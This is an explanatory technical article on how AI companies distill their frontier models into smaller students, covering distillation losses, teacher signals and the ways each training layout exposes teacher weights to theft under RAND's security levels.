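# Internal distillation of frontier AI models into smaller models, and its security exposure

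## What is internal distillation, and why do AI companies do it?

Knowledge distillation trains a neural network (the student) to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, network (the teacher). In internal distillation, the teacher is a company's own frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The company trains the student itself or licenses a partner to do it, as in Apple's arrangement with Google. The student costs less to run, answers faster and keeps much of the teacher's ability.

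News coverage often uses "distillation" to mean training on a rival model's answers without permission. Internal distillation breaks nobody's terms of service, but it has its own security problem. The teacher has to process very large amounts of text, which can put copies of the teacher on more machines, and the student is then deployed in far more places than the teacher.

### What a language model computes

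A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of learned numbers, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Whoever has the weights can run the model, and alter it, without the developer. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the model calculates one score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 scores. These are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

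pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that normally equals 1. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the token with the highest logit.

### The distillation loss

Ordinary training penalises a model for giving a low probability to whichever token came next in the real text. Distillation puts the teacher's whole list of probabilities in place of that one correct token. The penalty, or loss, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities q lie from the teacher's probabilities p:

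KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose that the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far reads "She poured the tea into the".

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability | Student's logit | Student's probability | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.576 | +0.096 |
| mug | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.212 | +0.035 |
| vase | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.212 | −0.077 |

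The loss is 0.054, and it would be zero if the two columns of probabilities matched. Training changes the student's weights to lower it. The push on each of the student's logits is the teacher's probability minus the student's: up 0.089 for "cup", up 0.033 for "mug", and down 0.122 for "vase". If the student had trained in the ordinary way on a text that continued with "cup", the pushes would have been up 0.424 for "cup" and down 0.212 for each of the others. Ordinary training would have treated "mug" the same as "vase", but the teacher's probabilities show that "mug" is a good second choice.

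Developers often write the loss slightly differently. In *Gemma 2* (2024), for example, Google DeepMind's Gemma Team minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Song and Zheng point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) that this equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot affect. In the example, 0.886 = 0.054 + 0.832. Some methods swap p and q and minimise the reverse KL divergence (0.068 here), which most heavily penalises tokens that the student rates much higher than the teacher does.

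None of these formulas includes the teacher's weights. Training the student requires the teacher's outputs at each position, and in principle the machine that computes them can be anywhere.

### Where the method comes from

The idea of distillation is older than frontier language models. In the mid-2000s, the most accurate classifiers were often ensembles, groups of hundreds or thousands of models that together produce one prediction. These took too much storage and time for a search engine, a handheld organiser or a hearing aid. In *Model compression*, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained smaller, faster models to replace such ensembles, usually without significant loss in performance.

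*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and added the temperature. A good teacher is nearly always right and very confident, so much of what it has learned shows only in the ratios between tiny probabilities. It may give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The first is a thousand times the second, but both are too small to have much effect on the loss. A higher temperature increases these probabilities, so they affect the loss more. In the tea example, a temperature of 2 changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimising the squared differences between the teacher's and student's logits.

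Their first experiment used a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network (the teacher) made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one (the student) made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the student also had to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted a single number, the student's built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits had taught it what a 3 looks like. They chose the adjustment by looking at test performance, which inflates the result somewhat.

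The method also worked on a speech recogniser close to the one in Android voice search, where a single student model kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain from averaging ten models.

Google now uses a close variant of the method in the 2015 distillation paper. In a May 2026 Google talk, Oriol Vinyals, one of the paper's three authors, describes the present recipe as simpler than the old one, with one excellent teacher in place of an ensemble of 50 and "some modest tweaks" to the original paper. This account comes from *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a third-party transcript by The Transcript Desk whose speaker labels are not always reliable.

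### Why companies do it now

AI companies distill models first of all to make them cheaper and faster. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, said in a February 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, that frontier models suit hard mathematics and deep reasoning but are too slow and expensive for many other uses. Delay matters more as people ask for longer pieces of work, such as a whole software package, because the model has to write many more tokens before it finishes. Google's answer is its Flash line of smaller models. According to Search Engine Journal, Gemini 3 Flash became the default for AI Mode in Google Search in December 2025. Smaller models are not always cheap, though, and Google raised its prices with Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

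Memory is another limit, since a phone cannot hold a frontier model. In *Introducing Gemma 3*, Google advertised the largest of its open Gemma 3 models as needing one graphics processor where competing models needed up to 32. Google's *Gemma 4* describes the smallest models in that family as designed to run offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, while saving memory and battery.

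Companies also use distillation because good text is finite and small models gain little from ordinary training on ever more of it. The Gemma Team used distillation to get around this, training its small models on more than 50 times the amount of text that theory recommends for their size. In a test on 500 billion tokens, a model with 2 billion weights averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks after ordinary training and 67.7 when it learned from a teacher model with 7 billion weights. Dean similarly says that a small model can benefit from many passes over the same data if it gets the larger model's logits each time.

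A company therefore needs the large model even if it earns its money from small ones. Dean says "you have to have the frontier model" before you can distil it into a good small one. Customers may see the distilled models first, however. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google repeatedly delayed its flagship Pro model over the same period.

### Which models are documented students

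The broadest statement by a developer comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which the company published that February. Frontier labs, it writes there, "routinely distill their own models to create smaller, cheaper versions for their customers". Anthropic names no model, so the sentence establishes the practice without establishing the parentage of any particular Claude model. Other developers have been more specific about theirs:

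- **Gemini Flash.** Google stated in May 2024, in Google's *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context*, that Gemini 1.5 Pro had trained 1.5 Flash by distillation. Dean and Vinyals both describe the same practice for later generations, without pairing each Flash model with a teacher.
- **Gemma 2.** The models with 2 and 9 billion weights are students. The Gemma Team trained the 27-billion model from scratch, and describes the step from 27 to 9 billion as its target distillation.
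- **Gemma 3.** Kamath, Ferret and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, state that the Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion weights, are products of distillation. They do not name the teacher.
- **Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill.** A review of current practice, Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), lists both. The small Qwen3 models learned from a large one by matching its logits. DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on the written reasoning of its own R1 model, with no probabilities involved.

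Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the teacher of smaller Llama 4 models, is another example. The Gemma 2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek cases are less sensitive than the others because the developers also published the weights of the large models. The Gemini case is more worrying because the most valuable teacher may be a model that no customer ever uses. When the interviewers asked whether Google was distilling from an unreleased "Ultra" model, Dean replied that the company has many kinds of models, that some are internal and not necessarily meant for release, and that it can distil from the Pro models "as well".

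Other small models are only presumed to be distilled. *The Future of Facts* (2026), an academic comparison of large and small models, marks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and nano as distilled in a table, but the label is the paper's, not OpenAI's. Hugging Face infers that Gemma 4 was distilled because its training recipe resembles Gemma 3's, while the abstract of Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the models' speed and small memory needs to design choices. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither is good evidence about how much ability passes from a teacher to a student.

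### Merging specialists of the same size

In 2026 many developers also use distillation to combine skills in one model, not only to make models smaller. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, can make it better at mathematics, but it can then lose some of that skill while it trains on something else. To work around this, developers train a separate specialist for each field and then distil all of them into one model. Hugging Face finds this approach in several large models, including DeepSeek-V4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the last of which had more than ten specialist teachers. The student writes its own answers and the teachers score every token, which is called on-policy distillation.

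These teachers are usually versions of the same base model and as large as the student, so the student needs the same protection as its teachers. But the teachers still have to run at scale, and there may be ten sets of frontier weights to guard during training instead of one. A company can have this problem even if it releases no small models.

### Why stolen weights matter, and RAND's security levels

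The standard account of the threat is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. A model's weights are the product of its training data, algorithms and computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights gets the trained model without that work or expense. To use it, he needs only its general design, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer can't limit or monitor what he does with it. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

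RAND grades defences by the strongest attacker that they can be expected to stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attacks that the defences can likely stop | Example of a measure for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort or no fixed target | Weights sit only on servers, and the company tracks every copy |
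| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | Except in production use, weights sit on a completely isolated network |

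RAND defines SL5 less strictly than the other levels, requiring only that one could "plausibly" claim such protection. In 2024, it judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapted the scale to protect research know-how.

RAND observes that a thief can get around strong defences if a second, less secure copy of the weights exists somewhere, and a cluster for training students is an obvious place for such a copy. RAND also observes that most work with a model does not require free access to read its weights. A teacher's weights might therefore be able to stay inside a teacher service, a set of servers that hold them and return only text or probabilities, while a student trains. The loss formula suggests that this is possible, but it leaves out the volume and speed that a real training run demands.

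A company also needs to know whether the student has enough of the teacher's ability to need the same level of protection. If it plans to publish the student, it has to determine this before release because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value. Even if the company guards the teacher perfectly, it could still release a student that is dangerous if misused.

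## What does a student model need from its teacher?

A student can learn from anything between the teacher's finished text and the values computed inside its layers. The choice affects security. A closed service can return text and probabilities, but the most detailed signals expose part of the teacher's internal computation, and one popular method starts from the teacher's own weights. In most published experiments so far, a few dozen probabilities per token seem to teach a student nearly as much as more detailed signals do, provided that the loss uses them well.

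### The signals and their losses

The table lists the signals from narrowest to widest. As before, p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The trainer is the group of machines that updates the student's weights.

| Signal | Loss for each token | Teacher's work | What the trainer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | −ln q(y), where the teacher wrote token y | Writes the answers | The text |
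| Log-probability of the sampled token | ln q(y) − ln p(y), where the student wrote token y | Reads the student's text | One number per token |
| Top-k logits | Σ p̄ᵢ ln(p̄ᵢ / qᵢ) over k tokens, or the reverse | Reads the text | k numbers per token, and which tokens they belong to |
| All logits | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) over the vocabulary, or the reverse | Reads the text | Often more than 100,000 numbers per token |
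| Final hidden state | The same, after the trainer computes the logits as W·h | Reads the text | A few thousand numbers per token, and the output head W once |
| Hidden states of earlier layers | Mean squared difference between h and R·s, both scaled to length 1 | Reads the text | A few thousand numbers per token for each layer |

In the top-k row, p̄ is the teacher's k probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. In the last two rows, h is a hidden state of the teacher, the list of numbers that a layer outputs. The student's hidden state, s, is usually shorter, so a small extra matrix R maps it to the teacher's length.

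Only the first row changes the teacher's work much. The teacher runs once per token to write an answer, because each token depends on the ones before it, but only once in total to score an existing text. Even to return a single probability, it has to calculate every logit, because softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. A narrower signal therefore saves traffic and storage but very little computation.

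The final hidden state is a compact form of all the logits, since multiplying it by the output head (the model's last weight matrix) gives them exactly. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the hidden state has 7,168 numbers (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026, *Let the Data Decide*). But the trainer needs a copy of the output head, which is part of the teacher's weights.

### Off-policy and on-policy training

In off-policy training, the student learns from a fixed body of text, which may come from the web or from the teacher. The company can run the teacher over this text once, store the results, and then train any number of students without the teacher. At Multiverse Computing, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) stored the teacher's 100 highest probabilities for each token instead of keeping the teacher loaded (*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*). This cut peak memory on one graphics processor from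 103 to 78 gigabytes and the time for a training step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds.

The weakness of off-policy training is exposure bias. In use, a model continues from its own words, including its mistakes, but the fixed text it trained on contains few of those mistakes. If the student in the tea example writes "vase", its training has not prepared it to continue from there. On-policy training, which developers also use to merge specialists, addresses this by having the student write the training text. In each round, the teacher scores the student's answers, the trainer updates the student's weights, and the updated student writes new answers. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, compares this to imitation learning, in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations the learner gets into.

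On-policy distillation needs the teacher until the run ends, because the student generates the training text as it learns. Some systems reuse answers from a slightly older version of the student, so the teacher doesn't have to keep pace with every step, but it still has to score new text regularly. On-policy distillation therefore usually requires a live connection between teacher and trainer throughout training. Off-policy distillation can be a single batch job, which the company finishes inside its protected zone, the part of its network where it keeps frontier weights.

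A live, stronger teacher does not always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-weight model that reinforcement learning had improved and distilled it from a 7-billion-weight model that scored slightly higher. The student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Distilling it from its own earlier version had nearly the same effect. The 7-billion-weight teacher came from the same family as that earlier version, and distillation returned the student to the family's old patterns. Teachers that had gained new skills through extra reinforcement learning produced much larger improvements. When teacher and student reason in very different styles, Li and colleagues recommend starting with off-policy training on the teacher's text, so one run may use both off-policy and on-policy signals.

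### Learning from text alone

The simplest method, sequence-level distillation, trains the student on the teacher's answers as if they were any other text. It is off-policy, so it suffers from exposure bias. Doing it on-policy looks impossible, because a teacher that returns only text gives no score for what the student wrote.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, got around this at Microsoft with Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). They add a second network, the discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student and gives each answer a score D. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with this loss:

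−ln σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student trains by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score for its answer as the reward. Both networks keep training, so the discriminator has to find new differences as the student improves. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student began getting high scores after about 300 steps by writing bloated answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

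OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat answered each of 200,000 chat prompts once. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and GPT-4o graded their answers. On held-out prompts of the same kind, the Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after sequence-level distillation and 50.8 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, sequence-level distillation often added little and sometimes lowered the score, while GAD improved every student.

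These gains are real but hard to interpret because the scale is so narrow. The 14-billion-parameter student was within two points of GPT-5-Chat before distillation and finished slightly ahead. The scores probably reflect the quality of chat answers more than ability on hard problems. For internal distillation, GAD's main attraction is that it trains the student on its own text without a live teacher. The teacher writes its answers once, and the discriminator then provides the training feedback.

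### One probability per token

A teacher that returns probabilities can score the student's text directly. At minimum, it returns one number per token, the log-probability of the token the student wrote. The loss, ln q(y) − ln p(y), is positive when the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does. The trainer treats this difference as a fixed penalty and multiplies it by ln q(y) to compute the update. Li and colleagues describe this as the most common form of on-policy distillation and include Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among their examples.

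In the tea example, the loss is −0.144 if the student writes "cup" or "mug" and +0.856 if it writes "vase". The student writes "vase" 21% of the time, so the average loss is 0.068, which is the reverse KL divergence. The standard deviation is 0.41, six times the average, so the trainer has to average over many tokens to estimate the divergence accurately.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPRD* that the problem gets worse late in training, because the useful part shrinks faster than the noise as the student approaches the teacher. Another drawback, according to Zhang, is that a penalty on "vase" lowers its probability without showing which token should gain instead.

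### Top-k logits in on-policy training

The obvious remedy is to return more probabilities. In the usual on-policy version, the trainer chooses k tokens, for example the 16 that the student rates highest. It rescales both models' probabilities over those tokens so that they add up to 1, and calculates the reverse KL divergence between them:

Σ q̄ᵢ ln(q̄ᵢ / p̄ᵢ), over the k tokens only

This removes most of the noise, but it ignores every token not on the list. Suppose k is 2 in the tea example and the list contains "cup" and "mug". The rescaled probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269 for both models, so the loss is zero, although the student gives "vase" more than twice the probability that the teacher does. Statisticians call this error bias, because averaging over more text does not remove it.

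Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*, remove the bias by adding one number. With aᵢ = ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), which the trainer treats as a constant, their loss is:

Σ aᵢ qᵢ over the k tokens, plus a(y) ln q(y) if the student wrote a token y that is not among them

The sum computes the contribution of the listed tokens exactly. The extra term estimates the contribution of the rest by sampling, as the sampled-token loss does, so it is noisy, but it applies only to the small remainder. On average, the update equals that of the full-vocabulary loss. The teacher returns at most k + 1 numbers per token.

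Meng and colleagues tested the three losses on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with k set to 16.

| Student | Before training | Sampled token | Top-16 | Top-16 with correction | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 21.8 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 17.7 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion weights | 60.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 68.6 | 69.7 |

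The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for the first two students and a 7-billion-parameter model for the third. The correction adds at most about 6% to training time. With the same formula but without this one extra number, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 5.8 points lower and the 1.7-billion-parameter student 10.8 points lower. The gain on programming tasks was much smaller, at 1.5 points over the sampled-token loss and 0.7 over plain top-16.

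The length of the list mattered less than the correction. With the correction in place, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 44.7 with a list of 8 tokens and 45.7 with 64. Taking the list from the student's top tokens, the teacher's or the overlap between them also made almost no difference. A company can therefore use a simple interface in which the teacher returns its own top tokens and the probability of the token that the student wrote, and the trainer does not have to request any others.

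### Top-k logits in off-policy training

In off-policy training, the student's probabilities still cover the whole vocabulary, but the trainer treats the teacher's probability for every unlisted token as zero. In the tea example with k = 2, the downward push on "vase" would be 0.212 instead of the correct 0.122. The distortion is small with longer lists. In a sample of a billion tokens, Yuan and colleagues found that the 64 most likely tokens held 97.2% of the teacher's probability and the 256 most likely held 98.9%. They also describe a variant that Google used for Gemma 3, which draws 256 tokens at random in proportion to the teacher's probabilities.

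Ryskulov and colleagues compared stored top-100 logits with a live teacher that supplied its full list of probabilities. The teacher was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and the student was a compact model derived from it with about 3.2 billion weights. The two training-loss curves were nearly identical, which shows that 100 logits closely reproduce the full loss. But the runs lasted only 15 steps, and the first 10 were a warm-up, in which the trainer gradually increases the size of the updates. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the two students would be equally good after long training, although there is no obvious source of a large difference.

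In a longer test at Baidu, Yuan and colleagues trained the same 24-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens with a DeepSeek-V3.1 teacher, changing only the length of the list.

| Tokens on the list (k) | How often the list contained the real next token | MATH-500 problems solved within 128 attempts | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.6% | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| 4 | 86.4% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
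| 16 | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.8% |
| 64 | 97.0% | 66.6% | 79.0% |
| 256 | 98.8% | 68.4% | 79.2% |

Lengthening the list beyond 16 tokens did not help with common sense and badly hurt performance in mathematics. The researchers suspect that a long list spreads the student's training over too many unlikely alternatives, which matters most when a long solution has to be exact. The sharp drop in mathematics between 16 and 64 tokens remains somewhat uncertain until someone repeats the experiment.

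In the same study, students trained on the real text without a teacher sometimes did as well as distilled students or better. Ordinary training produced a student that solved 84.4% of the MATH-500 problems, within a point of the best distilled student. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 44.0, against 39.7 for distillation with 256 tokens. The best overall recipe used ordinary training for mathematics and code and the teacher's probabilities for everything else. With the study's data, the teacher would then need to process only a third of the text.

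### DeepSeek's argument for using all the logits

DeepSeek, by contrast, compared student and teacher over the full vocabulary when it merged more than ten specialist models into one. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), argues that sampled-token losses produce noisy updates and often make training unstable, while using the full vocabulary gives steadier updates and passes on the teachers' knowledge more faithfully.

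Storing the full logits of ten teachers, at more than 100,000 per token for each teacher, takes too much space even on disk. DeepSeek instead stores only the final hidden states, and the trainer passes them through the teacher's output head to rebuild the full logits when it needs them. The trainer sorts the training examples by teacher so that only one output head at a time occupies GPU memory. The teachers' complete weights meanwhile stay in central storage.

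DeepSeek gives no measurements with its argument, but the other experiments partly test it and support the complaint about noise. The corrected top-16 loss beat the sampled-token loss by more than four points for every student that Meng and colleagues trained on mathematics. The sampled-token loss still helped, raising the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 21.8 to 40.7.

The case for the full vocabulary is much weaker. The 4-billion-parameter student came within 2 points of its teacher using 65 numbers per token, so the other 150,000 could add little. Li and colleagues found that the tokens on both models' top-k lists hold 97 to 99% of the probability, and that a loss restricted to these shared tokens works as well as one over the whole list. The 1.7-billion-parameter student was 19 points behind its teacher. Full logits might close some of that gap, but Meng and colleagues found the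 full-vocabulary loss too resource-intensive to test.

DeepSeek's choice could still be the better one at its scale. The tests above used models with at most 8 billion weights and answers of at most 8,192 tokens, while DeepSeek merges models with up to 1.6 trillion weights and trains them on texts of up to a million tokens. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's signal becomes less reliable further into a long answer and that instability starts there, so noise may do more damage in DeepSeek's setting.

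A developer that wants to keep its teacher behind a narrow service can use a corrected top-k loss, which avoids sending the trainer the hidden states and output head that DeepSeek's version of the full-vocabulary loss requires. On present evidence, the top-k loss works nearly as well, at least for small models learning mathematics.

### Hidden states of earlier layers

A teacher's logits show the result of its computation but not the intermediate steps, which Yang and colleagues argue a student should also learn from. In their method, the student generates its own text, as in ordinary on-policy distillation, and is trained to match the teacher's hidden states at several layers. The loss involves no random choice of token, so it also avoids the sampling noise.

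One test of matching hidden states used a student and a teacher with the same design and 1.5 billion weights each. The student that matched hidden states scored 2.7 points higher on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, than one trained with top-16 logits, and its training ran 1.44 times as fast. However, the comparison used the plain top-16 loss, which Meng and colleagues improved by two to four points by adding a single number per token. Hidden states might have no lead over that improved version.

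A student is normally smaller than its teacher, so their designs usually differ. Yang and colleagues therefore add a translation step that compresses both models' hidden states into a few shared numbers. For Qwen models with 4 billion and 1.7 billion weights, eight numbers were enough to make the two sets of states 95% similar.

The largest off-policy test of matching hidden states came from Google DeepMind in May 2026. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained students with 123 million and 735 million weights from a teacher with 3.4 billion, on up to 168 billion tokens. They stored the states of only the teacher's middle layer, because hidden states take a lot of space and can't be compressed by keeping only the top k entries. Every method had the same computing budget. Matching hidden states brought no consistent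 gain on benchmarks over training on logits alone. Students that first learned to match the middle layer and then trained on logits in the usual way did become slightly better at predicting text. The researchers conclude that the method may need a breakthrough before it matters much in pre-training.

Hidden states cannot replace logits either. Ryskulov and colleagues repaired the same compressed student with three different losses and tested it on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

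| Loss | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | about 28% | about 4% |
| Logits only | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Both | 60.6% | 67.5% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so the first student did little better than guessing. A likely explanation, from *OPMD* (2026), is that a student can closely reproduce the teacher's hidden states and still end up with states that its own later layers cannot use. The paper's method therefore first fits the teacher's states to the student's later layers, then trains the student to reproduce them. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) uses hidden states to merge several specialists, a setting where the models usually share a design.

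Standard serving software such as vLLM gives only limited access to the teacher's hidden states, but Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a tool that exports them and slows offline processing by only 0.4 to 6.8%. A better reason than technical difficulty for withholding hidden states is that they expose far more of the teacher, for a gain of zero to three points.

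### Students cut from the teacher's own weights

The methods described so far transfer only the teacher's outputs, but pruning also puts some of the teacher's weights into the student. The developer deletes parts of the trained teacher, such as whole layers or some of the units in each layer, and uses the rest as the student's starting point. The deletion damages the model, and distillation from the intact teacher then repairs it. NVIDIA's Minitron models are a well-known example, and Yuan and colleagues list Mistral's Ministral 3 as another.

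Yuan and colleagues made their own 24-billion student this way, in three rounds of cutting and repair:

| Model | Total weights | Tokens of distillation after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 Base | 671 billion | none |
| First cut | 128 billion | 1 trillion |
| Second cut | 59 billion | 200 billion |
| Third cut | 24 billion | 200 billion |

The final student has 36 layers where the original has 61, and its hidden states have 2,880 numbers instead of 7,168.

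Pruning is attractive because the student starts with weights from the teacher. According to Yuan and colleagues, the Minitron recipe needs only a small fraction of the original training data, so the teacher has less text to process during retraining. A student can also start from random weights, as Google DeepMind's student models did.

Pruning reduces traffic from the teacher but requires more access to it. The pruning program has to read the teacher's weights, so a service that returns text or probabilities isn't enough. A company can prune the model inside the protected zone and use an ordinary teacher service for the repair. But the newly pruned model still consists largely of weights copied from the teacher. In Yuan and colleagues' series, it was about a fifth the size of the original after the first cut. A company that did the same with a secret frontier model and moved the result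 to an ordinary training cluster would be moving part of the frontier weights there.

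## Where do the teacher's weights sit while a student trains?

Except in pruning, the trainer needs only the teacher's outputs, but some machine has to hold the teacher's weights to compute them. Companies and open-source projects arrange this in four ways. The choice largely determines who can copy the teacher, because weights normally sit unencrypted in GPU memory, where anyone who administers the server or runs code in the same job can read them.

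| Layout | Where the teacher's weights are | Who can normally read them |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student share GPUs | On every server that trains the student | Everyone who can run code in the student's training job |
| GPUs load teachers from central storage | In the store, and on whichever GPUs are running a teacher | Everyone with access to the store or to those GPUs |
| The teacher has its own servers | On those servers, though the trainer may get the output head | The people who run the teacher's servers |
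| The teacher runs once and the company keeps its outputs | On the servers of one batch job, until it ends | The people who run the batch job |

### Sharing GPUs

In the simplest layout, each GPU holds a slice of both models. The teacher and student process the same batch of text, and the training code compares their logits in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's ModelOpt and NeMo-RL can work this way, as can the open framework KDFlow.

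The teacher's weights are most exposed when they are loaded in the student's training job. Everyone who writes or debugs the training code can reach them, and so can a malicious software library that the code imports. A company can reduce the risk by training the student inside its protected zone, but then everyone who works on small models needs access to the zone, and the student occupies GPUs there for the whole run.

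The usual complaint about this layout is that it takes too much memory. Tu and Dong (2026), in *DisaggKD*, measured memory use with a 35-billion-weight Qwen3.5 teacher and a 9-billion-weight student on four servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. ModelOpt used 76.1 of the 79.1 gibibytes (GiB, slightly more than a gigabyte) available on each GPU. They estimated that the teacher's weights took only 15.8 GiB, while the logits and related buffers took 36.0. Tu and Dong wrote a loss calculation that processes a few tokens at a time and never holds the full table of logits. With it, both models fit on three servers, where ModelOpt's own loss ran out of memory. A company short of memory therefore doesn't always have to move the teacher elsewhere, at least when the teacher is this small.

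### Loading teachers from central storage

When DeepSeek merged more than ten specialist models, it could not keep them all in GPU memory at once. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a design in which the teachers' weights stay in storage shared by the whole cluster, and GPUs load a teacher only when they need it to process text. Each GPU takes a slice of the weights, as in ZeRO, a standard way of splitting a large model across many processors. The weights load in the background while other work continues. The teacher's final hidden states go into a central buffer for the trainer. DeepSeek says the design supports an effectively unbounded number of teachers, each with potentially trillions of weights.

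DeepSeek has since used the system at a larger scale, distilling more than 40 teachers into one student for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The best teacher for a given field may come from an earlier stage of development, so the teachers can differ in architecture from one another and from the student. DeepSeek may also change the set of active teachers during the run. If each teacher had 552 billion weights, as V4.1-Flash does, and each weight took one byte, the store would hold 22 terabytes of weights.

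A single store is easier to guard and monitor than dozens of copies, but a thief who gets into it can reach every teacher. The weights also leave the store each time a GPU loads them. RAND's example of an SL4 measure, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store, would slow this kind of training badly. The protected zone would have to include the store, the network and all the GPUs that run teachers.

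It is hard to tell how many GPUs that is. The V4 report doesn't state whether the GPUs that run the teachers also train the student. In V4.1-Flash's system, the student writes its answers and trains on the same GPUs in turn. DeepSeek's scheduler can also interrupt any task for a more urgent one, so a GPU that holds part of a teacher may soon be running an unrelated job. DeepSeek gives memory and data traffic as the reasons for its design, and it has less reason to worry about theft because it publishes its finished models. A company that keeps its teachers secret would have to add its own access controls.

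### Giving the teacher its own servers

In DisaggKD (Tu and Dong, October 2026), copies of the teacher run on separate servers from the student and send final hidden states, which are much smaller than full logits, to the trainer over the cluster's fast network. The teacher copies compute these states ahead of time, so a short queue is usually ready when the trainer needs it.

The separation is incomplete because the trainer also needs the teacher's output head, which the teacher's servers write once to a file. For the 35-billion-weight teacher, this file holds about half a billion weights, or 1.5% of the model, and the rest stay on the teacher's servers.

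Tu and Dong compared DisaggKD with layouts that share GPUs, including versions that use their own memory-saving loss. The table gives the median seconds per training step.

| Teacher and student (total weights) | Servers | Teacher on its own servers | Best result when sharing GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion to 9 billion | 2 | 284 | 147 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion to 9 billion | 3 | 74 | 72 |
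| Qwen3.5, 35 billion to 9 billion | 4 | 70 | 91 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion to 30 billion | 3 | 393 | Out of memory |
| Qwen3, 235 billion to 30 billion | 8 | 109 | 75 |
| Nemotron 3, 560 billion to 30 billion | 8 | 316 | No successful run |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion to 70 billion | 16 | 186 | 301 |

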